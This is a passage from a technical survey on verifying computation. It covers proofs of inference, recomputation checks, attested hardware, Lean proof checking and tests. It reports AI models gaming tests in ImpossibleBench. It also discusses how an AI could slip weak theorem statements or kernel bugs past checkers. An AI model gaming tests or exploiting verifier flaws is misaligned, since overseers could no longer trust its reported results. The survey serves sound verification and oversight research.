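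Aztec shows the risk of having no such powers. Its developers gave up their keys in April 2024, after a year of reminding users to withdraw. Halborn notes that nobody could then fix or limit the faults behind the first theft. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026) describes the second system robbed that June as a Stage 2 rollup, the category that depends least on trusted operators. The rating reflects who controls a system, so it does not guarantee that the circuits are correct.

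A power to pause would probably not have stopped the second theft once it began. Rekt reports that the thief finished about 37 minutes after funding the wallet, and the first public warning came three hours later. A withdrawal delay would have left time to respond. Somebody with the keys might also have used the three days after the first theft to secure the second contract.

Backstops have probably prevented losses, most clearly at Starknet, where outsiders could not submit a forged proof. But security then also depends on the people who control the backstops, and users cannot check their honesty with a proof. Optimism's safeguards were at least simpler than its dispute game, and the three later audits found no way around them.

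Requiring two proof systems to agree can reduce how often a council has to act, but only if the systems do not share faults. Two zkVMs that used Plonky3 could have inherited the same fault from it, and OtterSec (2026) found similar omissions in six systems from different developers. The prover also has to do the work twice, and somebody has to decide what happens when the systems disagree. A rollup could limit its council to settling disagreements, but if both systems accepted the same false result, nobody would have the authority to reject it.

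## Confirming that a named AI model produced an output

Developers have used proofs, dispute games and backstops mainly to protect blockchains. In AI, the most direct use of these tools is to confirm that a provider ran the model it advertised. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the provider's claim as y = F(W, x, r), where x is the customer's prompt, y is the reply, W is the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training), and r is a random seed that the provider did not choose.

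A proof that a named model produced a reply does not show that the reply is right, as in the earlier example of the AI coding service.

The customer also has to know which model the proof's commitment to the weights belongs to. Anyone can recompute the commitment if the weights are public. If they are secret, the commitment shows only that the same model answers every time, so a provider could have committed to a weaker model from the start.

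Providers can save money by substituting a smaller model, storing the weights with fewer bits, skipping layers or dropping earlier parts of a conversation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that customers can't detect occasional substitutions from the text alone. Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies serving the Kimi K2 model matched a reference version's use of tools only 61 to 72 percent of the time. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its service answer some English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference (running a trained model) could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

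### How a proof covers a neural network

A language model passes numbers through dozens of layers. Most of the computation consists of matrix multiplications, separated by non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

In a proof of inference, the verifier has only commitments to the matrices, so it can't run Freivalds' check on each product directly, and the prover uses sum-check instead. The earlier matrices A and B have a product C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the verifier randomly picks the multipliers 2 and 3 for the rows and 4 and 5 for the columns. Combining the entries of C with these multipliers gives 1,638. Combining the rows of A gives (11, 16), combining the columns of B gives (50, 68), and 11 × 50 + 16 × 68 is also 1,638. If the last entry of C were 51 instead of 50, the first result would be 1,653.

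For n-by-n matrices, this replaces a claim about n² entries with a claim about a sum of n products. Sum-check then reduces that claim to claims about one value from the encoding of A and one from the encoding of B. The prover opens both values from its commitments.

Non-linear functions are harder because circuits can only add and multiply. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that these functions and the rescaling steps between layers can account for most of a circuit's constraints. Many systems therefore use a public table that lists the correct output for each input. The prover shows that every input-output pair in its trace appears in the table.

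In one common method, the prover first turns each pair into a single number and states how often it used each row of the table. The verifier then compares two sums at a random value X. Each use of a number a adds 1/(X − a) to the first sum, and each table entry t that the prover used m times adds m/(X − t) to the second. If the prover used a number that is not in the table, the sums will almost certainly differ.

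This method can miss a false number if the prover repeats it enough times. Modulo 97, a prover that uses the same false number a exactly 97 times adds 97/(X − a) to the first sum. That term is zero, so the check doesn't detect the false number. Solberg's system does arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, but a proof for 16,384 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) needs about 700 billion lookups. The prover therefore has to split the lookups into groups of at most about a billion and prove each group's counts separately.

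Ordinary equations need similar care, because a sum that exceeds the prime wraps around. Solberg attaches limits to every equation to prevent this. In one test, the verifier rejected a forged proof but accepted the same proof without the relevant limit.

### From 13 billion to 400 billion parameters

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM produced proofs of inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights). At the start of 2025, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues) still put the overhead of a proof at 10,000 or more times the original computation. The best systems of late 2026 have reduced that overhead to less than 100 times.

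| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 seconds |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | Not stated | 16-core CPU | 21.8 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | One H100 | 223 seconds |

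*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, covers much smaller models than the others. The model used with FlashProve, Anthropic's system, is a mixture of experts that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Per parameter used and per token, FlashProve takes about a fiftieth of zkLLM's time, and Sable is about as fast as FlashProve on the model in the table. Solberg, who made this comparison, attributes part of the improvement over zkLLM to faster graphics cards.

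Some published estimates of the time required are misleading. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a calculation that zkLLM would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proving a reply of 2,000 tokens. The calculation multiplies both times by the number of tokens, but the provider commits to the weights only once, and a single proof can cover many tokens.

Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, and about 90 times as long as running a fast commercial-style 8-bit version. For FlashProve, Song reports 71 to 93 times, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95. At $2.50 an hour for the graphics card, Sable's 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, while running the model costs about 0.13 cents.

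Checking can also take longer than recomputing. Sable's verifier takes about 19 seconds on one processor core, while the graphics card runs the model in 1.86 seconds. The verifier doesn't need the weights or a graphics card, so the proof is useful to someone who lacks either. An auditor who has both could check the output about ten times faster by running the model again.

Memory has been another obstacle. *zkComposer* explains that most earlier systems produce one large proof for the whole model, so the memory they need grows with the amount of inference. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, which lets several machines work at once. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that *NanoZK*'s complete measurements stop at layers 128 numbers wide. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Solberg tested, has layers 2,048 wide. Sable also works layer by layer, and it recomputes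 values that would take too much memory to store.

### What the 2026 proofs leave out

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply but applies a looser test. Solberg reports that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and accepts a reply as complete even if the provider cut it short. Sable checks every token, the random sampling and where the reply ends. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, which develops Sable, so this comparison comes from a competitor.

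Sable's main weakness is that it doesn't keep a model's weights secret. Each proof reveals a few values from the computation, and an observer could recover the weights after about 19,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes, compared with about 141 megabytes for Sable's 4,096-token proof. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove the protocol secure, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

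Proofs need whole numbers, but most providers serve models that run in floating-point arithmetic, so both systems prove an integer version of the model instead. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token as most likely as the original does at 86.3 percent of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3 percent higher. The loss is smaller on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, where the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

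A provider can serve the integer version of the model, as Solberg proposes. If it serves the original but bases its proofs on the integer version, the two will sometimes choose different tokens, and even an honest provider then cannot prove its reply.

Song avoids the substitution by proving a random sample of the original floating-point computation and allowing for small rounding differences. By default, the prover proves 315 samples per reply, which catches a provider only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens in a reply are wrong. Lowering that threshold to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving.

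Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly the whole computation. That argument is reasonable for a provider that wants to cut costs, but the guarantee gives little protection against one that wants to change a few words in an important reply, a case Song explicitly excludes.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) weakens the guarantee further to gain speed. Its prover commits to every intermediate value, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference with a 7-billion-parameter model. As with the earlier audits, checking a sample can easily miss a single wrong step.

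### Why honest runs give different answers

A verifier that has the weights can run the model again and compare the results. But the results often differ even when both runs use the same model and input, because the computer rounds floating-point numbers to a fixed number of digits after every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

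Graphics cards split long sums among thousands of small processors. The order of addition can slightly change the result, and it depends on the card, the software and how many customers' requests the server is handling together. In a mixture of experts, other customers' requests can even affect which parts of the model process a token. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects everything that follows. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the most likely token.

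Work by He and the lab showed that software can remove much of this variation on one type of card by making the calculation independent of the number of requests. Exact comparison then works, but it is harder when the provider and verifier use different cards.

### Reproducible operators and Verde

Gensyn, a company that develops a network for machine learning, wrote a library called RepOps that makes different graphics cards add numbers in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps can calculate many entries at once while adding the terms of each in a set order.

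The fixed order leaves some of the card's capacity idle. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer each task took than with standard software:

| Model | Card | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
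| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

These tests used 32-bit numbers on a single card. Providers usually serve large models with 16 or fewer bits, often across several cards, so the table does not show how much overhead RepOps would add for them.

Verde, Gensyn's dispute system, uses these operators. A customer gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results differ, Verde narrows the disagreement to one training or inference step and then to one operation in that step, such as a matrix product. A referee then repeats that operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model.

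To settle disputes over training, providers also have to save the model's state from time to time. If a provider saves 20 states during training, then reruns the disputed stretch and saves 20 more within it, and so on, it repeats less than 6 percent of the training. Saving 100 states at a time reduces the repeated training to about 1 percent, but takes several terabytes of storage for an 8-billion-parameter model.

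With the 8-billion-parameter model, two providers would together do about four times the work of one ordinary run. This is much less than a proof requires, but at least one provider has to be honest, as in other dispute games. Arun and colleagues warn that providers could collude, or rent machines in the same data centre and suffer the same fault. A company with secret weights would have to share them with a second provider, which few companies would accept.

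### Activation fingerprints

A verifier can also tolerate small differences instead of removing them. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a short fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. The fingerprint records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the activations are close enough to those in the fingerprint.

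Ong and colleagues reported that TOPLOC achieved perfect detection in their tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models fails to detect smaller changes, including quantization, which means storing the model's numbers with fewer bits. But a separate classifier they trained on TOPLOC's fingerprints detected 4-bit weights from only a few tokens, so the fingerprints contained enough information to detect that change.

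Activation-DiFR creates a fingerprint by compressing the activations with a random projection that the provider and verifier share. It needs 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Fingerprints show that the right model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate a reply with a cheaper model, run the advertised model over it once and send a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save nothing, because the provider still has to run the advertised model. But they also note that models often process finished text three to five times faster than they write new text. This suggests that a provider with a very cheap substitute could still save money.

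### Testing the tokens themselves

Token-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, tests how the provider chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The sampling software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed can generate the same random numbers and repeat the choice.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.40 for "road" and 12.39 for "street", and the provider chose "street". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but would be unlikely to explain a gap of 3.00. Token-DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens, after capping the largest so that one odd token does not dominate the result.

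More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when both sides ran the right model. But more than 95 percent often matched even when the provider had made a small change, so the verifier needs many tokens to tell the two apart:

| Change by the provider | Tokens needed by Token-DiFR | Tokens needed by Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit weights | About 300 | About 2 to 4 |
| 8-bit storage of earlier context | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4 to 20 |
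| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | Cannot detect it |
| Slightly more random choices (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | A few thousand, but unreliable for one model | Cannot detect it |

The figures come from tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, with the threshold set to wrongly flag at most 1 percent of honest batches. An auditor who checks 1,000 honest batches could wrongly flag about ten. Testing again helps if the false alarms are random, but an honest provider with unusual hardware or software might fail repeatedly.

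In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one honest implementation differed from the others about as much as a version that stored earlier context in 8 bits, so they left it out of the main comparison. Even without it, Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. Detection improved when the GPUs matched or when the test gave more weight to rare, large differences.

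Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider. The verifier has to run the model on the replies it checks, which costs at most a few dollars per million tokens. Sharing the seed also prevents a form of cheating that a simpler test allows. That test measures only how likely the reply's tokens are according to the advertised model, so a provider with a 4-bit model could pass it by adjusting the randomness until the average likelihood looked right.

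Many services don't let customers set the seed. Customers can still ask for replies with no randomness and check those, but a dishonest provider could run the advertised model only for such requests. Both DiFR methods also require the verifier to have the model's weights, so outsiders can't use these methods on a model whose weights are secret, though its owner can check its own servers.

### Attested hardware

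Attestation works with secret weights and unmodified floating-point arithmetic. The provider's chip holds a private key, and its manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the expected program. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old signature.

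The measured software also has to check a hash of the weights, or the customer learns which program is running but not which model it loaded. In an AI server, the processor and the graphics card each produce an attestation and encrypt the data they exchange.

This encryption causes most of the slowdown. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, tested Nvidia's H100 card in 2024 and found that typical requests to a language model took less than 7 percent longer. For large models and long texts, the slowdown was close to zero. That is far less overhead than a proof or a second run.

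The customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's ability to protect secrets. Song adds that the approach ties a provider to certain graphics cards and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze, the guarantee for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

Three research teams showed in autumn 2025 how cheap a physical attack can be. Each attached a small device between a server's processor and its memory:

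| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | About $50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | An Intel server's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Attestation on newer Intel and AMD servers |

Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked on newer servers with DDR5. TEE.fail also got around Nvidia's protection for AI workloads, which relies on a protected processor in the same machine. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign false statements about what a server is running, and the signatures will look genuine.

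Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable when a customer fears hackers who break in over the internet, but it is poorly suited to checking a provider, because the provider owns the machine or rents it from someone who does. The customer then has to trust the people guarding the data centre as well as the chip.

These attacks presumably matter less when a company checks its own AI system, because software can't install a device on a circuit board. The system would need human help or a flaw in the chip's firmware to carry one out.

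### Proofs of training

A developer might also want to prove how it trained a model, for example to show that it used only certain data. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves the model's state during training and a verifier repeats the stretches where the weights changed most. Arun and colleagues write that the method lacks rigorous guarantees and that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on it. They cite *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023). Cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees but take much longer. Arun and colleagues put the time to prove one training step of a small network at about 15 minutes, so proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years on the same equipment. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the committed weights achieve a stated score on public text,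 not how the developer produced them. Verde can settle disputes over a whole training run if a second, honest party repeats the training. Nobody has yet published a practical succinct proof for the full training of a large language model.

### The three methods compared

| | Succinct proof | Recomputation | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 41 to 50 times the inference for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, 71 to 93 times for FlashProve | At least one more run for Verde, plus slower operators; one pass over each sampled reply for DiFR | Under 7% for typical requests on an H100 |
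| What the customer has to trust | The hash functions, the circuit and the verifier's code | One honest provider for Verde; a verifier with the weights for DiFR | The manufacturer and whoever has access to the machine |
| Secret weights | FlashProve hides them, Sable does not | Every party that repeats the work needs them | The provider can keep them secret |
| Ordinary floating-point model | No, except for sampled proofs | Yes for DiFR; Verde needs special operators | Yes |
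| Main known weaknesses | Missing constraints, lower accuracy, and unchecked sampling in FlashProve | Collusion, false alarms, and small changes that look like rounding | Physical attacks with equipment costing $50 to $1,000 |

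## AI work that carries a machine-checkable proof

In mathematics and some software, an AI system can supply a proof that its result is correct. A small program can then check the proof, whichever model produced it. Most recent work of this kind uses Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof term, which is an expression that records every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel checks that the steps fit together. For example, one theorem states that n² is even whenever n is even. To prove that 6² is even, a proof term can apply this theorem to the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even. The kernel checks that these match the inputs the theorem takes, and it would reject the term if it contained a proof that 4 is even instead.

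Authors usually write short commands called tactics, which other parts of Lean expand into proof terms. A bug in a tactic does not normally let a false theorem through, because the kernel still checks the resulting proof term.

All proofs start from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and a command lists every axiom a given theorem depends on. An author can skip part of a proof by writing "sorry", and the gap appears in the list as an extra axiom.

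The kernel reads the whole proof, so it needs no random questions, hash functions or secret keys. If Lean's logic is consistent and the kernel implements it correctly, no prover can get a false statement accepted, however capable it is. The disadvantage is that the proof can be very long. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that compiling it quickly exhausted the memory of the author's own machine, but succeeded on a machine Anthropic provided, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

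The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and "malicious" proofs, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The most demanding check uses Lean's *Comparator*, which builds the proof in a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer) and then tests whether the proved statement matches one the reader supplied.

| Check | What it rules out | What the reader still has to trust |
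|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Gaps in this proof | Every imported file and its axioms |
| List of axioms | Gaps and added axioms in imported files | The honesty of the files' authors |
| Replaying the stored proofs | Theorems that code added without a kernel check | That no author attacked the checking process in a more sophisticated way |
| Comparator | Altered statements and code that attacks the reader's system | The reader's own statement, the sandbox, Comparator and the kernel |

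### What the matrix-multiplication proof covers

OpenAI's paper on the exponent of matrix multiplication came with a statement in Comparator's format. Maier found the statement short and readable. It defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, and counts each operation as one step. Each output must equal the correct entry of the matrix product as an exact algebraic identity. The exponent is the lower limit of the growth rates that such programs can achieve, and the theorem is that it equals 9/4. A reader who accepts these definitions does not have to follow the proof, which is 257,771 lines of Lean, excluding the standard library. Go Check Yourself found that the proof used only the three standard axioms and had no gaps.

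The Lean theorem does not cover everything in the paper. The paper's bound for matrices of a fixed size has no Lean proof. OpenAI also used prose, not Lean, for the step that turns part of the argument into a lower bound for ordinary logic circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. Go Check Yourself gives a Lean proof of that step.

It also proved that a circuit for this task exists. This guards against a mistaken definition of "circuit" that allows no circuit to do the task, which would make any claim about all circuits that do it true but worthless. The proof may seem unnecessary because a circuit can compare every pair of items, but one of the SP1 theorems failed in a similar way, because no input could satisfy its assumptions.

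According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's collection that come with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered the paper's main theorem.

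### Bugs in the kernel and the compiler

According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a Lean checker, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the current kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that exploiting this bug required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

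The other bug was more serious. Lean's kernel failed to check some parts of one complicated kind of definition, so it could accept a proof of any false statement (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Mathematicians have long believed the conjecture, which says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one. Comparator did not protect against this bug (Lean Language Reference, 2026, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*). Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report on July 28.

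A second kernel, nanoda, also accepted the false proof. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently in another programming language, but the week-old version that checked the proof had a different bug, which the proof also exploited. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, concluded that independent kernels still help, because the false proof needed two separate bugs.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), published two days earlier, is more sceptical of independent checkers. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. De Moura's account gives some evidence against this. An OpenAI system specialised in security found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its developer had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

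Lean now includes four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true in a standard model of set theory, assuming that set theory is consistent. It rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's code, but not in the compiler that turns the code into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to produce a second version, con-ron, in Rust. A compiler bug would then go unnoticed only if it affected both versions. The extra assurance takes little computation, since con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

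Faults outside the kernel can also mislead a reader. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's check marks beside a very short and meaningless "proof" of the theorem. A fault in a function that extracts parts of a text caused this. Lean can also use compiled code for long calculations inside a proof, and the reader then has to trust the compiler as well. In older versions of Lean, a proof's list of axioms shows when it uses compiled code this way.

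These bugs are a greater concern if an AI system looks for them by itself. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to. However, AI has clearly made such bugs easier to find.

### Theorems that do not match the claim

No kernel can determine whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers a, b and c, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the equation has a solution, and the statement cannot be proved.

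A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it by using a subtraction that never goes below zero, which is the standard rule for natural numbers in Lean. Under this rule 6 − 20 is 0, so 3 and 3 meet a condition that (3 + 3) − 20 must be 0. The same two primes satisfy the misstated conjecture for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated theorem was true. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 equalled only one of them.

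We can infer that an AI system trying to get its work accepted has more to gain from a weak statement than from a false one. Similarly, a missing equation in a circuit is more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

Experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed each translation in depth. They then had AI models audit the results, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the models found that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team corrected the mistakes before releasing the statements, and nobody had found another by October 2026.

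Older collections have similar problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 statements in a widely used test set that no prover could prove, because of errors such as missing brackets. Browning and colleagues report that by October 2026 contributors had merged 511 corrections of misstated problems into Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mathematical problems in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the project, reports that about 83 percent of the first 291 corrections fixed mistranslations of an accurate and explicit source.

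AI provers now help find these errors. The project's developers regularly run them on its problems, and a surprising proof or disproof usually exposes a faulty statement. One example is problem 124 in a well-known list of Paul Erdős's problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that an AI system called Aristotle solved a weaker version than Erdős intended, and that people noticed the error only after seeing how trivial the proof was. *Formal Conjectures* describes only an unintended extra assumption, which Aristotle's proof did not use.

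Some statements are too long to check by eye. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean took more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of the finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked all of them. The best evidence that they were right was that the proof succeeded, since many mistakes would have made the theorem false. But a successful proof would not reveal mistakes that made the theorem easier to prove.

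It is safer to agree on the statement before anyone has a proof. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, it used the statement already in Formal Conjectures with only technical changes. Comparator can automatically confirm that the proved statement matches the agreed one, but not fully when the prover also has to fill in part of the statement. If a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, for example, the prover could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the two are equivalent without settling the question. Lean's advice for such challenges is therefore to add a further check, possibly by a person.

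### Verified software

The same method applies to programs. The developer writes a specification, and the AI system supplies the code and a proof that the code meets it. A specification for the sorting routine in the earlier example might require the output to be in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

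*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often language models could write verified code from specifications that people or earlier projects had supplied. On one set of 157 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 76 percent in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but only 31 percent in Verus, a similar tool for Rust programs. On a larger set of 4,006 Lean tasks, it succeeded on 38 percent. Adding a plain English description did not help, and GPT-5 did worse with one in both Dafny and Verus.

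Models have improved quickly at the easier job of completing proofs for existing code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on DafnyBench, a test of this skill, rose from about 68 percent in the original study to 89 percent. About 96 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one of the models tested. These models are several generations old. con-leche shows that by late 2026 an AI system could write and verify a substantial program with expert supervision.

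Writing the specification is a separate skill from writing the code or the proof. In Verina, a 2025 benchmark that tests this skill, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote specifications that accepted all correct programs and rejected all incorrect ones for only about half of the tasks. A user who lets the same AI system write the code, the proof and the specification may therefore receive a valid proof that the code meets a specification too weak to rule out incorrect programs.

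The compression program lean-zip, which AI wrote and verified in Lean, shows how much a good specification can guarantee. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, up to a chosen size limit (Lean, 2026). This guarantee is valuable, but a program that left the data uncompressed would also satisfy it. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a search for bugs in lean-zip that found none in the verified code but two elsewhere. One was in the code that opens ZIP files, which had no specification. A tiny file that falsely declared an enormous size could crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses.

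Researchers had seen the same pattern before AI wrote such programs. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three co-authors published a study of three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most occurred where verified code interacted with something unverified, such as the network or the file system. The rest were in specifications and verification tools, and none was in the protocols the developers had verified. Fonseca's team then built a tool to test the interactions between verified and unverified parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

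### Tests as a cheaper check

A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected output. Tests take far less work to write than a proof. They also exercise the compiled program together with its unverified parts, which is why they found most of the bugs in Fonseca's study. But they cover only the inputs that someone chose. A program that fails on one input in a million has a 99.99 percent chance of passing 100 random tests.

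That figure assumes that the prover does not know the tests. A sorting routine that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes a test whose input is 3, 1, 2. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured how often AI models take such shortcuts in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring those instructions. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time, and more capable models generally passed more often.

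Hiding the tests from the model reduced the cheating rate to almost zero. In Freivalds' check, the verifier takes the same precaution by choosing the random vector only after the prover has delivered its matrix. Keeping tests hidden is harder during training, because a model rewarded for passing them can gradually learn what they contain. The measured rates come from tasks designed to be impossible, so they do not indicate how often models cheat on ordinary ones.

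### Self-proving models

In *Models that prove their own correctness* (2025), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum propose training a model to convince a verifier directly that its answer is correct. The developer first chooses a task that has an interactive proof, with a verifier that is sound against every possible prover. The model then learns to give an answer and respond to the verifier's questions about it.

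Soundness comes entirely from the verifier, so it holds for every input and for any model, including one that training has made deceptive. Training affects only completeness. A model counts as self-proving if it gives a correct answer and proves it for most inputs from a given source. If the proof fails, the answer may still be right.

The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model can prove it by supplying the multipliers −1 and 3, since −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. A claim of 12 fails because 12 does not divide 30, and a claim of 3 fails because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

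The team trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, in several ways:

| Training method | Answers the model proved |
|---|---|
| Imitating conversations that the verifier accepted | 60% |
| The same, followed by rewards when the verifier accepted the model's own proofs | 78% |
| Imitating conversations that also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation | 96% |

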